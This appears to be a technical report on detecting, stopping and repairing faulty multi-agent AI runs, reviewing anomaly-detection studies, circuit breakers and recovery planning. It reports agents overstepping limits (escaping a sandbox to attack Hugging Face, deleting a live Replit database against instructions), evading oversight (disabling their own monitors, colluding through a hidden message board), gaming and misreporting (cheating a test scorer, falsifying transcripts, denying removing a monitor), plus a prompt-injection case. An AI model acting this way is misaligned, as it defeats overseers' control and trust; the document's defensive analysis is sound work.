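XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Its lead over SVDD is small on the stock assistant, which is encouraging for operators because SVDD learns from normal runs, and these are much easier to collect than labeled failures. But about 62 percent of the stock traces and 64 percent of the research traces were anomalous, so a program that always answered "anomaly" would have been right that often.

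Pathak and colleagues mistakenly give the size of the larger dataset as 4,275 traces. Their counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous traces add up to 4,725, which matches their design of 525 requests, three sets of instructions and three models (525 × 3 × 3). The accuracy and error counts in their test results also imply about 709 test traces, which is 15 percent of 4,725. They probably swapped two digits, and the results don't depend on the stated total.

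The labels are a more serious problem. Pathak and colleagues counted a run as anomalous if it showed drift, a cycle or an error. Drift meant any departure from the path experts had defined as correct for the request, and a cycle meant that an agent or tool ran more than once. Every healthy invoice run would therefore count as anomalous, because the matching agent uses the same search tool for each of twelve invoices.

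The rule also makes detection easier than it should be. The features include the total number of steps and the number of different steps. If the total is larger, a step was repeated, so a method can recover the "cycle" label by comparing the two numbers. These path features were among the most influential for both XGBoost and SVDD, and cycles appear in 1,484 of the 2,921 anomalous stock traces. An error status appears in 1,245 of the anomalous traces, including some with cycles. These failures are not silent, and a one-line rule could find them.

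The methods missed the failures that best fit the study's title. XGBoost missed 13 of 438 anomalies in the stock test, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three others. Pathak and colleagues found that hard cases took short, wrong paths without a repeated step or an error, so their features looked normal. The labels also didn't cover answers that left out requested details, although the study lists these among silent failures. The 98 percent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the methods would catch the run that pays for 120 units.

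XGBoost's verdicts agree with the labels slightly less than the human annotators agreed with each other on the stock assistant, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.96 compared with 0.976. Pathak and colleagues argue that their methods outperformed the annotators' agreement, but the 97.6 percent they report for that agreement is a kappa, so it isn't comparable with an accuracy of 98 percent.

### How many alarms would be true

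In production, most runs are normal, and even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than true ones. If p is the share of runs that are anomalous, r the recall and f the share of normal runs that raise an alarm:

share of alarms that are true = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Pathak and colleagues report precision figures that imply one false alarm for XGBoost and nine for SVDD on about 271 normal stock traces. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day, of which 100 (1 percent) are anomalous. At the same error rates, XGBoost would find 97 of the 100 and raise about 37 false alarms (9,900 × 1/271), while SVDD would find 96 and raise about 329.

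| System and method | False alarms in the test | Alarms per day | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock assistant, XGBoost | 1 of 271 | 134 | 73% |
| Stock assistant, SVDD | 9 of 271 | 425 | 23% |
| Research assistant, XGBoost | 6 of 49 | 1,311 | 8% |
| Research assistant, SVDD | 12 of 49 | 2,522 | 4% |

XGBoost and SVDD had almost equal accuracy on the stock assistant, but SVDD would produce nine times as many false alarms for staff to review. At $2 per review, reviewing SVDD's alarms would cost $850 a day, compared with $267 for XGBoost's. If anomalies were ten times rarer, only 21 percent of XGBoost's alarms and 3 percent of SVDD's would be real anomalies.

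These figures are rough because one false alarm among 271 traces is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 2 percent. Between a third and nearly all of XGBoost's alarms might therefore be real. An operator can narrow that range by testing a detector on several thousand healthy runs before relying on it.

The base rate also affects what an alarm should trigger. A detector with SVDD's error rate that stopped every run it flagged would interrupt about 329 healthy runs a day, while the 99 percent reliability target allows only 100 failures. If a second check before anyone acts removed nine in ten of the false alarms and kept nine in ten of the true ones, about 73 percent of the remaining alarms would be true, but ten more anomalies would go unnoticed.

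### Checking the order of tool calls

Reducing a trace to counts discards much of its information. A payment agent that pays before checking the purchase order makes the same number of calls as one that checks first, but a check on the sequence of calls can tell the two apart.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a detector that learns permitted sequences from past normal runs. It uses only the tool calls that pass through a gateway, with their inputs, outputs and order, so it doesn't need the agents' prompts or reasoning. It works in four steps:

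1. It arranges the tools in levels, according to which tools usually lead to which others. Tools on the same level may run in any order.
2. It splits each past run into short sequences that follow these levels.
3. A language model summarizes the conditions under which each sequence is normal. In a clinic, for example, knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics.
4. For a new run, the detector first checks whether each sequence has occurred before. If so, a language model checks whether its content meets the conditions.

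Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on an agent that directs patients to clinic departments and another that submits purchasing requests. For each agent, they used 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar order of calls, and the other half had a familiar order but inconsistent content, such as a referral of a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat department.

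With TraceAegis, the best F1 scores were 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for purchasing. The same language models scored 0.850 and 0.648 without it. The high scores depended on dividing runs into short sequences. When Liu and colleagues removed that step in the clinic test, the best model's score fell from 0.965 to 0.756, and another model's fell from 0.948 to 0.499.

TraceAegis was also tested inside a technology company, on a working system that looks for software vulnerabilities. It detected 132 of the 140 altered sequences (94.3 percent) that internal testers had created. In one attack, hidden instructions in a file caused the agent to write its report before verifying its findings. Each call was plausible on its own, so a filter that examined one call at a time would probably have missed the change.

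Liu and colleagues don't report how many healthy runs TraceAegis flagged at the company. In the clinic test, the best version's scores imply about 10 false alarms on 300 normal traces. If 1 percent of traces were anomalous, only about 23 percent of its alarms would be true, about the same share as for SVDD on the stock assistant.

TraceAegis also depends on the history it learns from. It treats a new but legitimate route to the right answer as an anomaly until someone adds that route. A faulty run in the training data is a worse problem, because new data can add relationships between tools but never remove them. The faulty pattern therefore stays permitted until the operator rebuilds the model.

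### Language models that read traces

A language model can read a trace and judge whether the agents did what the user asked. It can use the content of messages and documents, which most statistical methods reduce to numbers, and it can explain its verdict. Operators often call such a model a judge.

The accuracy of judges varies widely. In Advani's test, Gemini Flash 1.5 reached an F1 score of 0.95, slightly higher than his specialized model's. Solomon and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge several multi-agent systems, each with equal numbers of normal and faulty runs. It was right about 91 percent of the time when the fault was biased answers, but only 57 percent when the fault was invented facts. When the fault came from malicious instructions on a website, it flagged 97 percent of the affected runs but also 87 percent of the healthy ones. Both judges are old models, and current ones may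 do better.

Reading traces also takes time and money. A judge that reads 20,000 tokens of an invoice run on Opus 5.5 adds 8 cents to a run that costs a dollar, or $800 a day for 10,000 runs. Long traces may need shortening first, and Wang and colleagues warn that if this step removes the decisive part, later analysis cannot recover it. The judge also reads text that may have misled the agent, including any hidden instructions. If a delivery record in the trace is wrong, the judge cannot detect the error unless it can check the warehouse.

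Finding the faulty step in a run is harder than deciding that something went wrong, but it may save an operator from restarting the whole run. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find that step. They began with 34,436 good runs from mathematics, programming, web navigation and other fields. In each, they changed one step and had a language model continue from the error. This produced 31,742 faulty runs with a known starting point for the fault, and they paired each with its original.

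The faults fell into three groups of about equal size: an agent failed at the task, completed it with wasted steps, or continued when the task was already finished or impossible. Human reviewers checked 500 of the labels and agreed with the type of fault 96.2 percent of the time and with its position 94.5 percent of the time.

| Model | F1 score for detection | Found the exact faulty step |
|---|---|---|
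| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters, no special training | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, no special training | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, no special training | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD, trained from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 | 81.8% | 53.8% |

To get credit for finding the faulty step, a model also had to give a description of the error that roughly matched the correct one. This requirement matters because models in an earlier trial scored about 71.5 percent on position alone, often by guessing. Even so, TrajAD failed to identify the step nearly half the time, so a program that automatically resumed from its answer would often start in the wrong place.

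Training helped less with types of task that were missing from the training data. When the researchers excluded all tasks in simulated physical environments from training, TrajAD detected faults in them almost as well as before, with an F1 score of 83.1 percent instead of 83.8 percent. But it found the exact step where the fault occurred only 38.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent after training on such tasks. The researchers conclude that general-purpose models fail at locating errors regardless of size, but the largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters, which is too small to support a conclusion about the most capable models.

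Yeh and colleagues trained a model, OAT, only on successful runs. OAT learns how the numbers inside a language model usually change while the language model processes the steps of a successful run, then scores each step of a failed run by its distance from that pattern. After training on fewer than 100 successful runs, OAT reached an F1 score of 0.435 for finding the steps that caused a failure, compared with 0.181 for GPT-5 and 0.255 for picking a step at random.

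OAT's advantage over simpler methods was much smaller, because an isolation forest scored 0.411 on the same data. More than half of the steps that OAT flagged had not caused the failure. On failures from multi-agent systems, which it had not trained on, it scored 0.21 to 0.23, depending on how it selected the steps. OAT also works only after someone has established that a run failed, so it can help diagnose failures but can't detect them.

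### Monitoring a run in progress

A detector that needs the completed trace can find a wrong payment only after the payment agent has made it. Wang and colleagues list nine studies of anomaly detection in agent traces. In four of them, the detector can produce its main result during the run, and only two of those four apply to multi-agent systems. The methods in the IBM study need completed runs.

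LumiMAS, which Solomon and colleagues designed to add little delay, records when each agent starts and finishes, every model call and every tool call. From this record, one small neural network learns normal patterns in measurements such as tokens and duration, and another learns normal patterns in the agents' text. Each network compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. Because both train only on normal runs, they reconstruct unfamiliar ones poorly, and a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. A third network combines the results.

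Solomon and colleagues simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each test application, then tested the detector on 100 normal and 100 faulty runs. For applications that used GPT-4o mini, the combined detector gave these results:

| Fault | Accuracy | Healthy runs that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions on a website | 94.1% | 6.0% |
| Malicious instructions from the user | 80.2% | 23.8% |
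| Invented facts | 76.5% | 11.6% |
| Biased answers | 66.4% | 32.6% |
| False information planted in a database | 47.7% | 65.4% |

The detector did best when a fault changed how the system ran. The malicious website sent agents from link to link, which increased the number of calls and the time they took. False information in a database changed only the content, and the combined detector did worse than chance on those runs. The text network alone was right 71.5 percent of the time on them, so adding the other measurements made the result worse.

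LumiMAS took 0.057 seconds per decision on average, about 148 times faster than the quickest language-model judge in the comparison, so checking every run is practical. Across all the faults, it caught 76.8 percent of faulty runs but also raised an alarm on 26.7 percent of healthy ones. At those rates, a system with 10,000 runs a day and 1 percent anomalies would produce about 2,700 alarms a day, and fewer than 3 percent of them would be true.

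To reduce this burden, LumiMAS sends each suspicious record to a language model, which classifies the fault or marks the run as harmless. A second language model then looks for the agent responsible. Solomon and colleagues report that the first model cut false alarms by about 60 percent. In the same example, more than 1,000 healthy runs a day would still raise an alarm. Even if the extra check dismissed no real faults, only about 7 percent of alarms would be correct. LumiMAS also confused many attacks with ordinary cases of an agent inventing facts, so its explanation could mislead staff.

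Methods trained only on normal runs often still need known failures to set the alarm threshold. Advani chose the threshold that performed best on a set of normal and faulty runs, as did Solomon and colleagues. An operator without examples of failure can instead choose an acceptable rate of false alarms. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from healthy runs, for instance, would limit false alarms to 1 percent of healthy runs. The operator would then know how many false alarms to expect each day, but not how many faults the detector misses.

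### When normal behavior changes

Every learned baseline describes a particular system at a particular time. When the operator changes the model, a tool or the agents' instructions, healthy runs may begin to look abnormal, a problem called baseline shift.

Changing the model can cause false alarms even if the agents do the same work. Suppose invoice runs average 160,000 input tokens, with a standard deviation of 15,000, and the operator has set an alarm at 205,000. If the operator then switches to a model that splits text into 30 percent more tokens, the average rises to 208,000 and more than half of all healthy runs trigger the alarm. A baseline for the number of tool calls would not change here, but it could if the new model planned its work differently.

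The opposite error, a missed alarm, is harder to notice. If the new model uses fewer tokens, a run that wastes a third of its budget may still fall within the old model's normal range. An operator who watches only the number of alarms would see nothing wrong.

Solomon and colleagues found that replacing a tool required retraining LumiMAS, while rewording a task but keeping a similar meaning usually did not. Retraining took only about 1.1 hours on an ordinary processor. Collecting reliable normal runs takes longer. A company with 10,000 runs a day would have 2,000 new ones within five hours, but checking them all at three minutes each would take 100 hours of staff time. Most operators would have to check a sample and accept that a few faulty runs enter the baseline.

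Each run's trace should record the versions of the model, tools and instructions so that the operator can keep a separate baseline for each combination. Until a new baseline includes enough runs, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same test jobs and compare their traces. Rules about permitted tools and hand-offs still work during this period because they don't depend on past averages.

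Retraining an anomaly detector on recent runs can cause it to miss a persistent fault. Suppose a new model stops checking delivery records for invoices under $500. A detector retrained on its runs would not flag the missing checks, and may flag a run that includes them. A written rule requiring a delivery search for every paid invoice would raise an alarm on the first run that skipped one.

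## Stopping a run and everything it started

After an alarm, a run keeps spending money and changing data until something stops it. Ending the orchestrating agent's program is often not enough, because its sub-agents may run on other machines, its payments may be waiting at the bank, and the scheduler may start the same job again an hour later.

### The circuit breaker

In ordinary software, a circuit breaker is a small piece of code between a program and a server it calls. While the breaker is closed, calls go through and the breaker counts failures. After a set number of failures, it opens and refuses every call immediately, without contacting the server. After a waiting period, it becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. The breaker closes if the trial succeeds and restarts the waiting period if the trial fails.

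If the warehouse's server went down, the three layers of retries in the earlier example would send it 27 requests for a single record. With a breaker that opens after five failures, the server would get five requests and then perhaps one a minute. This would give it a chance to recover, and the agents would find out at once that the lookup is unavailable.

A breaker that guards a run has a different job, because the fault lies with the caller:

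| | Guarding a failing server | Guarding a run |
|---|---|---|
| What has gone wrong | The server | The agents that make the calls |
| What the breaker protects | The server and the programs waiting for it | Money and data outside the run |
| What opens it | Errors and slow responses | A spending limit, a broken rule or an alarm, even if every call succeeds |
| What it blocks | Calls to one server | Every model call and tool call in the run |
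| What closes it | A successful trial after a wait | A person or program that has found the cause |

Waiting often helps a server, but it doesn't correct an agent that has misread a delivery record. A trial call is also riskier with agents, because the payment agent's next call could send money. In the half-open state, a run should therefore only read data or make changes that a person approves one at a time.

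### What a stop has to reach

| | Why it can outlast the agent | How the operator stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in flight | The provider has already begun the work | Cancel the request if the provider allows it, and keep the money reserved until the cost is known |
| Sub-agents | They run as separate processes | Refuse every call that carries the run's identifier |
| Queued and scheduled jobs | A scheduler starts them later | Mark the run as stopped, and have every job check the mark before it starts |
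| Retries | Each layer treats the refusal as a temporary fault | Return an error that means "do not retry" |
| Credentials | Keys and accounts stay valid after the run ends | Revoke them, including any that the agents created |
| Work at other companies | The bank acts on requests it already has | Cancel them through the bank |

Retries can undo a stop without anyone noticing. When the breaker blocks the matching agent's calls, the orchestrating agent may treat this as an ordinary failure and give the task to a new matching agent. If the new agent has a different identifier, the breaker won't block its calls.

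Giving each run its own credentials closes this gap, because revoking them also blocks calls with a missing or new identifier. If all runs share one key, revoking it interrupts every run.

A stop can also arrive in the middle of a write. Suppose the payment agent has sent the seventh of ten payments to the bank and the bank hasn't replied. The bank may already have processed it, so sending it again could pay the supplier twice. The operator has to check with the bank, using the payment's reference. If the operator has just revoked the agent's credential, it needs one of its own to do this.

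It is usually better to let a short write finish, record the result and refuse the next write. A long write, such as a bulk deletion, is an exception, because letting it finish could do more harm than interrupting it. Model calls can end at once, because they change nothing outside the run.

Databases can group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. Stopping a run partway through a transaction leaves the data as it was before the transaction began. But no transaction covers both the company's accounting system and its bank, so a stopped run can leave an invoice approved but unpaid, and someone has to repair the record.

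### Why the switch sits outside the agent

An instruction to stop in an agent's prompt is only more text for the model to process, so the model may not follow it. An agent waiting for a slow tool also won't receive the instruction until the tool returns. A breaker in a gateway or in the service that issues credentials works regardless of what the model generates.

The agent must also not have permission to change the breaker. Ye and Tan compared eight popular frameworks for building agents and found that all of them offer timeouts and step limits. These settings help against loops, but they are often part of the same program as the agent, and a coding agent may be able to edit that program.

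OpenAI reported two such cases in October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On October 3, an agent fixing a testing system had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. It switched off the alerts meant for the company's security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring off.

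OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed their instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. The answer makes little difference to where the switch should go, because an agent with write access can also disable a breaker by accident.

### What a delay costs

A run's loss depends on how fast it spends and how long the operator takes to notice, decide and act:

loss = spending rate × (detection delay + decision delay + stopping delay) + cost of calls in flight

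The accounting agent that ran up about $50,000 in under an hour spent more than $833 a minute, so each five minutes of delay in stopping it cost about $4,200. It made about four calls a second, at an average of $3.33 each. Mandiant's account doesn't include call durations, but assuming each call took 30 seconds, about 125 were in progress at any moment, and they would add roughly $420 after the stop.

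| Response | Detection | Decision | Stopping | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit | 10 seconds | none | 5 seconds | about $625 |
| Engineer on call | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute | about $11,250 |

The delays in this table are invented, but even if an engineer responded quickly, the loss would be 18 times as large as with an automatic limit. At this spending rate, the first response has to be automatic.

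GetOnStack's loop spent money much more slowly. If its doubtful total of $47,000 is right and all of it fell within the loop's 11 days, the agents spent about $3 a minute, so a five-minute delay in stopping them would have cost about $15. Almost the whole loss came from the delay in detecting the loop, and a quicker decision or a faster switch would have saved very little.

The formula assumes a steady rate. If a run's history keeps growing, later minutes cost more than earlier ones, so the operator should use the current rate instead of the average.

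Model costs can also be the smaller part of the loss. A faulty payment agent that schedules a $1,500 payment every ten seconds puts $45,000 at risk in five minutes, while its model calls might cost a few dollars. For agents with write access, the rate in the formula should include the value of what they change.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of an environment meant to have no internet access and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In a technical report of August 26, OpenAI gives this sequence:

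| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a message for other agents on a shared server that supplies software packages |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to ExploitGym, and the on-call team advises that stopping the run is not required |
| July 5 | After the server fails, staff find that agents have taken it over. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
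| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt system |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, which begins stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI recognizes that its agents were probably responsible, tells Hugging Face and starts containment |
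| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

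METR took no payment, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact nonpublic information. The researchers had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. Their review did not cover OpenAI's response, so the dates of detection and containment come only from OpenAI.

According to that account, the attack on Hugging Face ended a week before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Many of the agents' runs had ended on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. OpenAI discovered the attack through the July 19 alert, which came from separate activity by agents breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. A detector for outgoing attacks might have raised the alarm earlier.

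Responders also took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs after the monitoring tool raised the alert, from 12:03 to 17:37 UTC. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning. At Hugging Face, agents had gone from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. At that speed, waiting until the next working day to stop an agent would be too late.

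The cleanup covered more than the running tests. On July 20, responders shut down six groups of programs that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also arranged to remove files that agents had placed on another company's service. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but it found and stopped another version on July 29. On July 19, before this cleanup, agents from a different model had recovered keys left by earlier runs and used them to regain administrator access. Revoking the first agents' credentials would not have prevented this as long as the keys still worked.

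OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The June 27 alarm supports that reading, because staff received it and correctly traced it to the test, so the delay that mattered then was in deciding how to respond. Stopping that one run might still not have prevented the attack, since a broader stop on July 5 did not prevent it.

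OpenAI has since extended monitoring that it had used mainly for internal coding, and aims to cover every internal workload in which a model can use tools. A monitor checks the model's intermediate reasoning and tool calls for behavior such as deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Staff should receive a notice within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

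OpenAI is also developing tools to halt tests across the company by type of task or agent, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It made this claim after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't give a false alarm rate. The new rule to pause a run when in doubt seems more important, because on June 27 staff received an alarm and let the run continue.

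Those time limits would be too long for a run that spends money quickly. If a pause had come an hour after the suspicious activity, the accounting agent would already have lost the full $50,000.

California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents on November 16, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of these cases. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how many of them needed an emergency stop or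 how long each stop took. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### Halting, pausing or restricting

An operator can halt a suspicious run at once, pause it until a person has looked at it, or let it continue with fewer permissions.

| Response | In the invoice run | Cost if the run was sound | Risk if it was not |
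|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | All agents stop and lose their credentials | Someone works out how far the run got and starts a new one | Calls in flight and payments already scheduled |
| Pause | Agents make no new calls but keep their history | A delay until someone is free | The same, and the reviewer may wrongly let it continue |
| Restrict | Matching continues, but the payment agent can only read | Payments go out late | More spending and more wrong results, but no new payments |

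Halting is right when a run does serious harm each minute it continues. A pause suits a run that someone can check quickly, and can also apply to a single tool call. In one mode of OpenAI's coding product Codex, a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary tests on some of the July runs, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

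Restricting a run interrupts the least work, but it can backfire with a capable model. OpenAI found that the models in the July incident had learned during training to probe their surroundings, particularly when expected tools were missing or broken. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent that loses its payment tool but is still instructed to pay ten invoices is in a similar position. The operator should change the task along with the permissions, for example by asking only for a list of proposed payments.

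The choice also depends on how likely the alarm is to be true. If p is the chance that the run is bad, H the harm that stopping would prevent and C the cost of interrupting a sound run, stopping is worthwhile on average when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or H > C × (1 − p) / p

At $20 per interruption, the detectors from the IBM study would justify a stop at very different levels of harm:

| Detector | Share of alarms that are true | Harm that justifies a stop |
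|---|---|---|
| Stock assistant, XGBoost | 73% | above $7 |
| Stock assistant, SVDD | 23% | above $67 |
| Research assistant, SVDD | 4% | above $480 |

A payment of several thousand dollars to the wrong account exceeds all of these amounts, so even a weak alarm can justify stopping the payment agent. If the matching agent wastes $4 of tokens, that exceeds none of them, and even a fairly strong alarm may justify only a note. TokenOps tries cheaper calls before it halts a run, so it suits wasted tokens better than mistaken payments.

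C rises sharply when the operator can't tell which runs are affected. Halting the whole invoice system for an hour would interrupt about 417 runs and cost $8,340 at $20 each. If the operator can block the payment tool for every run and let the matching continue, most of that work isn't lost.

### Resuming after a stop

Ye and Tan's contracts have no paused state, so work that continues after a stop needs a new contract. The operator should subtract what the first attempt spent from the new contract's budget, because otherwise a run that keeps stopping and restarting could exceed any limit.

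A paused agent that resumes with its full history keeps whatever misled it, such as a wrong delivery record or a hidden instruction in a document. Starting with an empty history removes the misleading text, but also removes useful information, such as the fact that six of ten payments have gone through. It is safer to start a new history and add a list of completed payments from the bank's records, because the agent's own summary is a poor source.

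Operators need to check the trace too. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of them. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use. Operators can compare the trace with records that the agents can't write to, so that they don't have to depend on either finding.

The next step is a half-open period. The company could process one supplier's invoices with a clerk approving each payment, then those of a few dozen suppliers, before restoring normal service.

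OpenAI's tests in July show what can happen when a fix covers only part of the cause. On July 5 and 6, staff rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential and blocked the weakness that agents had used. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents had reached the internet by 00:06 UTC on July 8. The leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the agents' message board or understood its importance. OpenAI had also trained the main model while the earlier message board was in use, so rebuilding the server did not remove what the model had learned. After the second stop, OpenAI began approving each workload separately before letting it run again.

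## Undoing what agents have changed

Stopping a run leaves its changes in place. To undo them, an operator has to know what each change was and what kind it was, because a wrong number in a database and a payment to a stranger need different repairs.

### Four classes of action

Suppose a purchasing agent restocks a shop's warehouse. It places an order with a supplier, updates the stock records, pays a deposit and sends an e-mail about delivery. The operator may be able to hold an action until someone approves it, restore the old data from a saved copy, or offset the action with a new one, called a compensation. If none of these works, the action is irreversible.

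| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterward | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock update | Hold back | Restore the old count | Decisions that others made using the wrong count |
| Purchase order | Hold back | Compensate by canceling the order | A cancellation fee, or goods already on the way |
| Payment | Hold back, or cancel a scheduled payment | Compensate with a refund | Bank fees, or the whole loss if the recipient refuses |
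| E-mail | Hold back | Irreversible | Whatever the recipient read and did |

Whether a company can undo an action alone can change within hours. The company can cancel a payment scheduled for tomorrow morning, but once the bank sends the money, it needs the supplier's cooperation to get it back. An operator can schedule an agent's payments for the next day to leave a night for finding mistakes.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) classifies tool calls by whether a later action can undo them and whether the system can delay them. It has a separate category for actions that are reversible at a cost, such as a hotel booking with a cancellation fee. This helps an operator because cancelling 50 such bookings could cost more than the original mistake.

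Holding back every action would be safe but slow. If a person needs three minutes to approve an action, 1,000 actions a day take 50 hours of staff time. Delaying stock updates would also lead the shop to sell goods it no longer had. It makes sense to hold back e-mails and large payments but let the agent change stock counts at once, provided that the operator keeps the old values.

### Snapshots and recovery objectives

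A snapshot is a complete copy of the data at one moment. Operators plan snapshots around two targets. The recovery point objective is the longest period of recent changes they accept losing, and the recovery time objective is the longest outage they accept.

Snapshots every hour meet a one-hour recovery point objective if the database crashes, because everyone notices a crash. An agent's mistake can go unnoticed for much longer, and every snapshot taken in the meantime contains it. The operator then has to return to the last snapshot before the mistake:

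greatest loss from a full restore = time between snapshots + detection delay

Replit's *September 4, 2026* (2026) announced scheduled backups for customers of its software-building platform, with one full restore point a day. If staff discover an agent's error two days after it happened, restoring the last good copy could lose up to three days of changes. Customers choose how long to keep backups, within their plan's limits. In this example, keeping them for less than three days could leave only copies that contain the error.

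### An error at 09:20

Suppose the shop takes a snapshot at 09:00. At 09:20 an agent misreads a file and overwrites the stock counts of 50 products. Staff discover the error at 10:00. By then, customers have placed 400 valid orders since the snapshot.

A full restore removes the wrong counts, but it also deletes all 400 orders. It doesn't reverse the customers' card payments or recall the confirmations they received, so the shop would owe goods to people it has no record of. Staff could re-enter the orders from the payment provider's records. At three minutes each, this would take 20 hours and cost $800 at $40 an hour.

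If the database also logs every change, the operator can restore the 09:00 snapshot and replay the log until just before 09:20. If orders arrive at a steady rate, this recovers about 133 of them and loses 267.

Selective repair keeps the live database, with all its orders, and corrects only what the agent changed:

1. Block further changes by the agent, and stop sales of the 50 products.
2. Restore the snapshot to a separate copy, so that staff can look up old values.
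3. Use the run identifier to list every record that the run changed.
4. Work out what each value should be now, including the valid changes since the snapshot.
5. Write the corrections, log them and check a sample against the shelves.

Working out the current value is the hard part, as one product shows:

| Time | Event | Recorded stock | True stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Snapshot | 500 | 500 |
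| 09:00–09:20 | Customers buy 8 | 492 | 492 |
| 09:20 | The agent overwrites the count with 50 | 50 | 492 |
| 09:20–10:00 | Customers buy 22 | 28 | 470 |

The agent lowered the count by 442, so adding 442 to the current 28 gives the correct count, 470. Copying the snapshot's value would give 500, which is 30 too many, and restoring the value from just before the error would give 492, which is 22 too many. Adding 442 works because every later change was a subtraction. If a clerk had counted the shelves at 09:45 and entered the true figure, adding 442 would create a new error.

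At five minutes per product, repairing 50 counts takes a little over four hours and costs about $167, compared with $800 for re-entering the orders. With more than 240 damaged records, the full restore would take less staff time. Selective repair requires the database to store the run identifier with each change. Without that identifier, staff would have to compare the whole snapshot with the live data and decide which differences came from the agent and which from the 400 orders.

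The recovery time objective can change the choice. If the shop has to be selling everything again within an hour, one person can't repair 50 counts in time, but five could.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin said he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that the database held thousands of entries.

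In July 18 posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him its rollback feature did not cover databases, that a rollback was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He added that Replit had been wrong and "the rollback did work."

In a reply on July 20, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted live data and called this "unacceptable." NDTV reports that he also said Replit had backups and could restore them with one click after an agent's mistake. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* says Lemkin had no way to roll back the changes, but Lemkin later posted that recovery was possible.

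The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback covering "any database changes and AI conversation context." The guide also said that a rollback affects the "entire development environment," which leaves unclear whether it covers live data. Lemkin's doubt was reasonable, but he could resolve it only by trying the feature. Vanlightly notes that Lemkin recovered the data because he went against the agent's advice.

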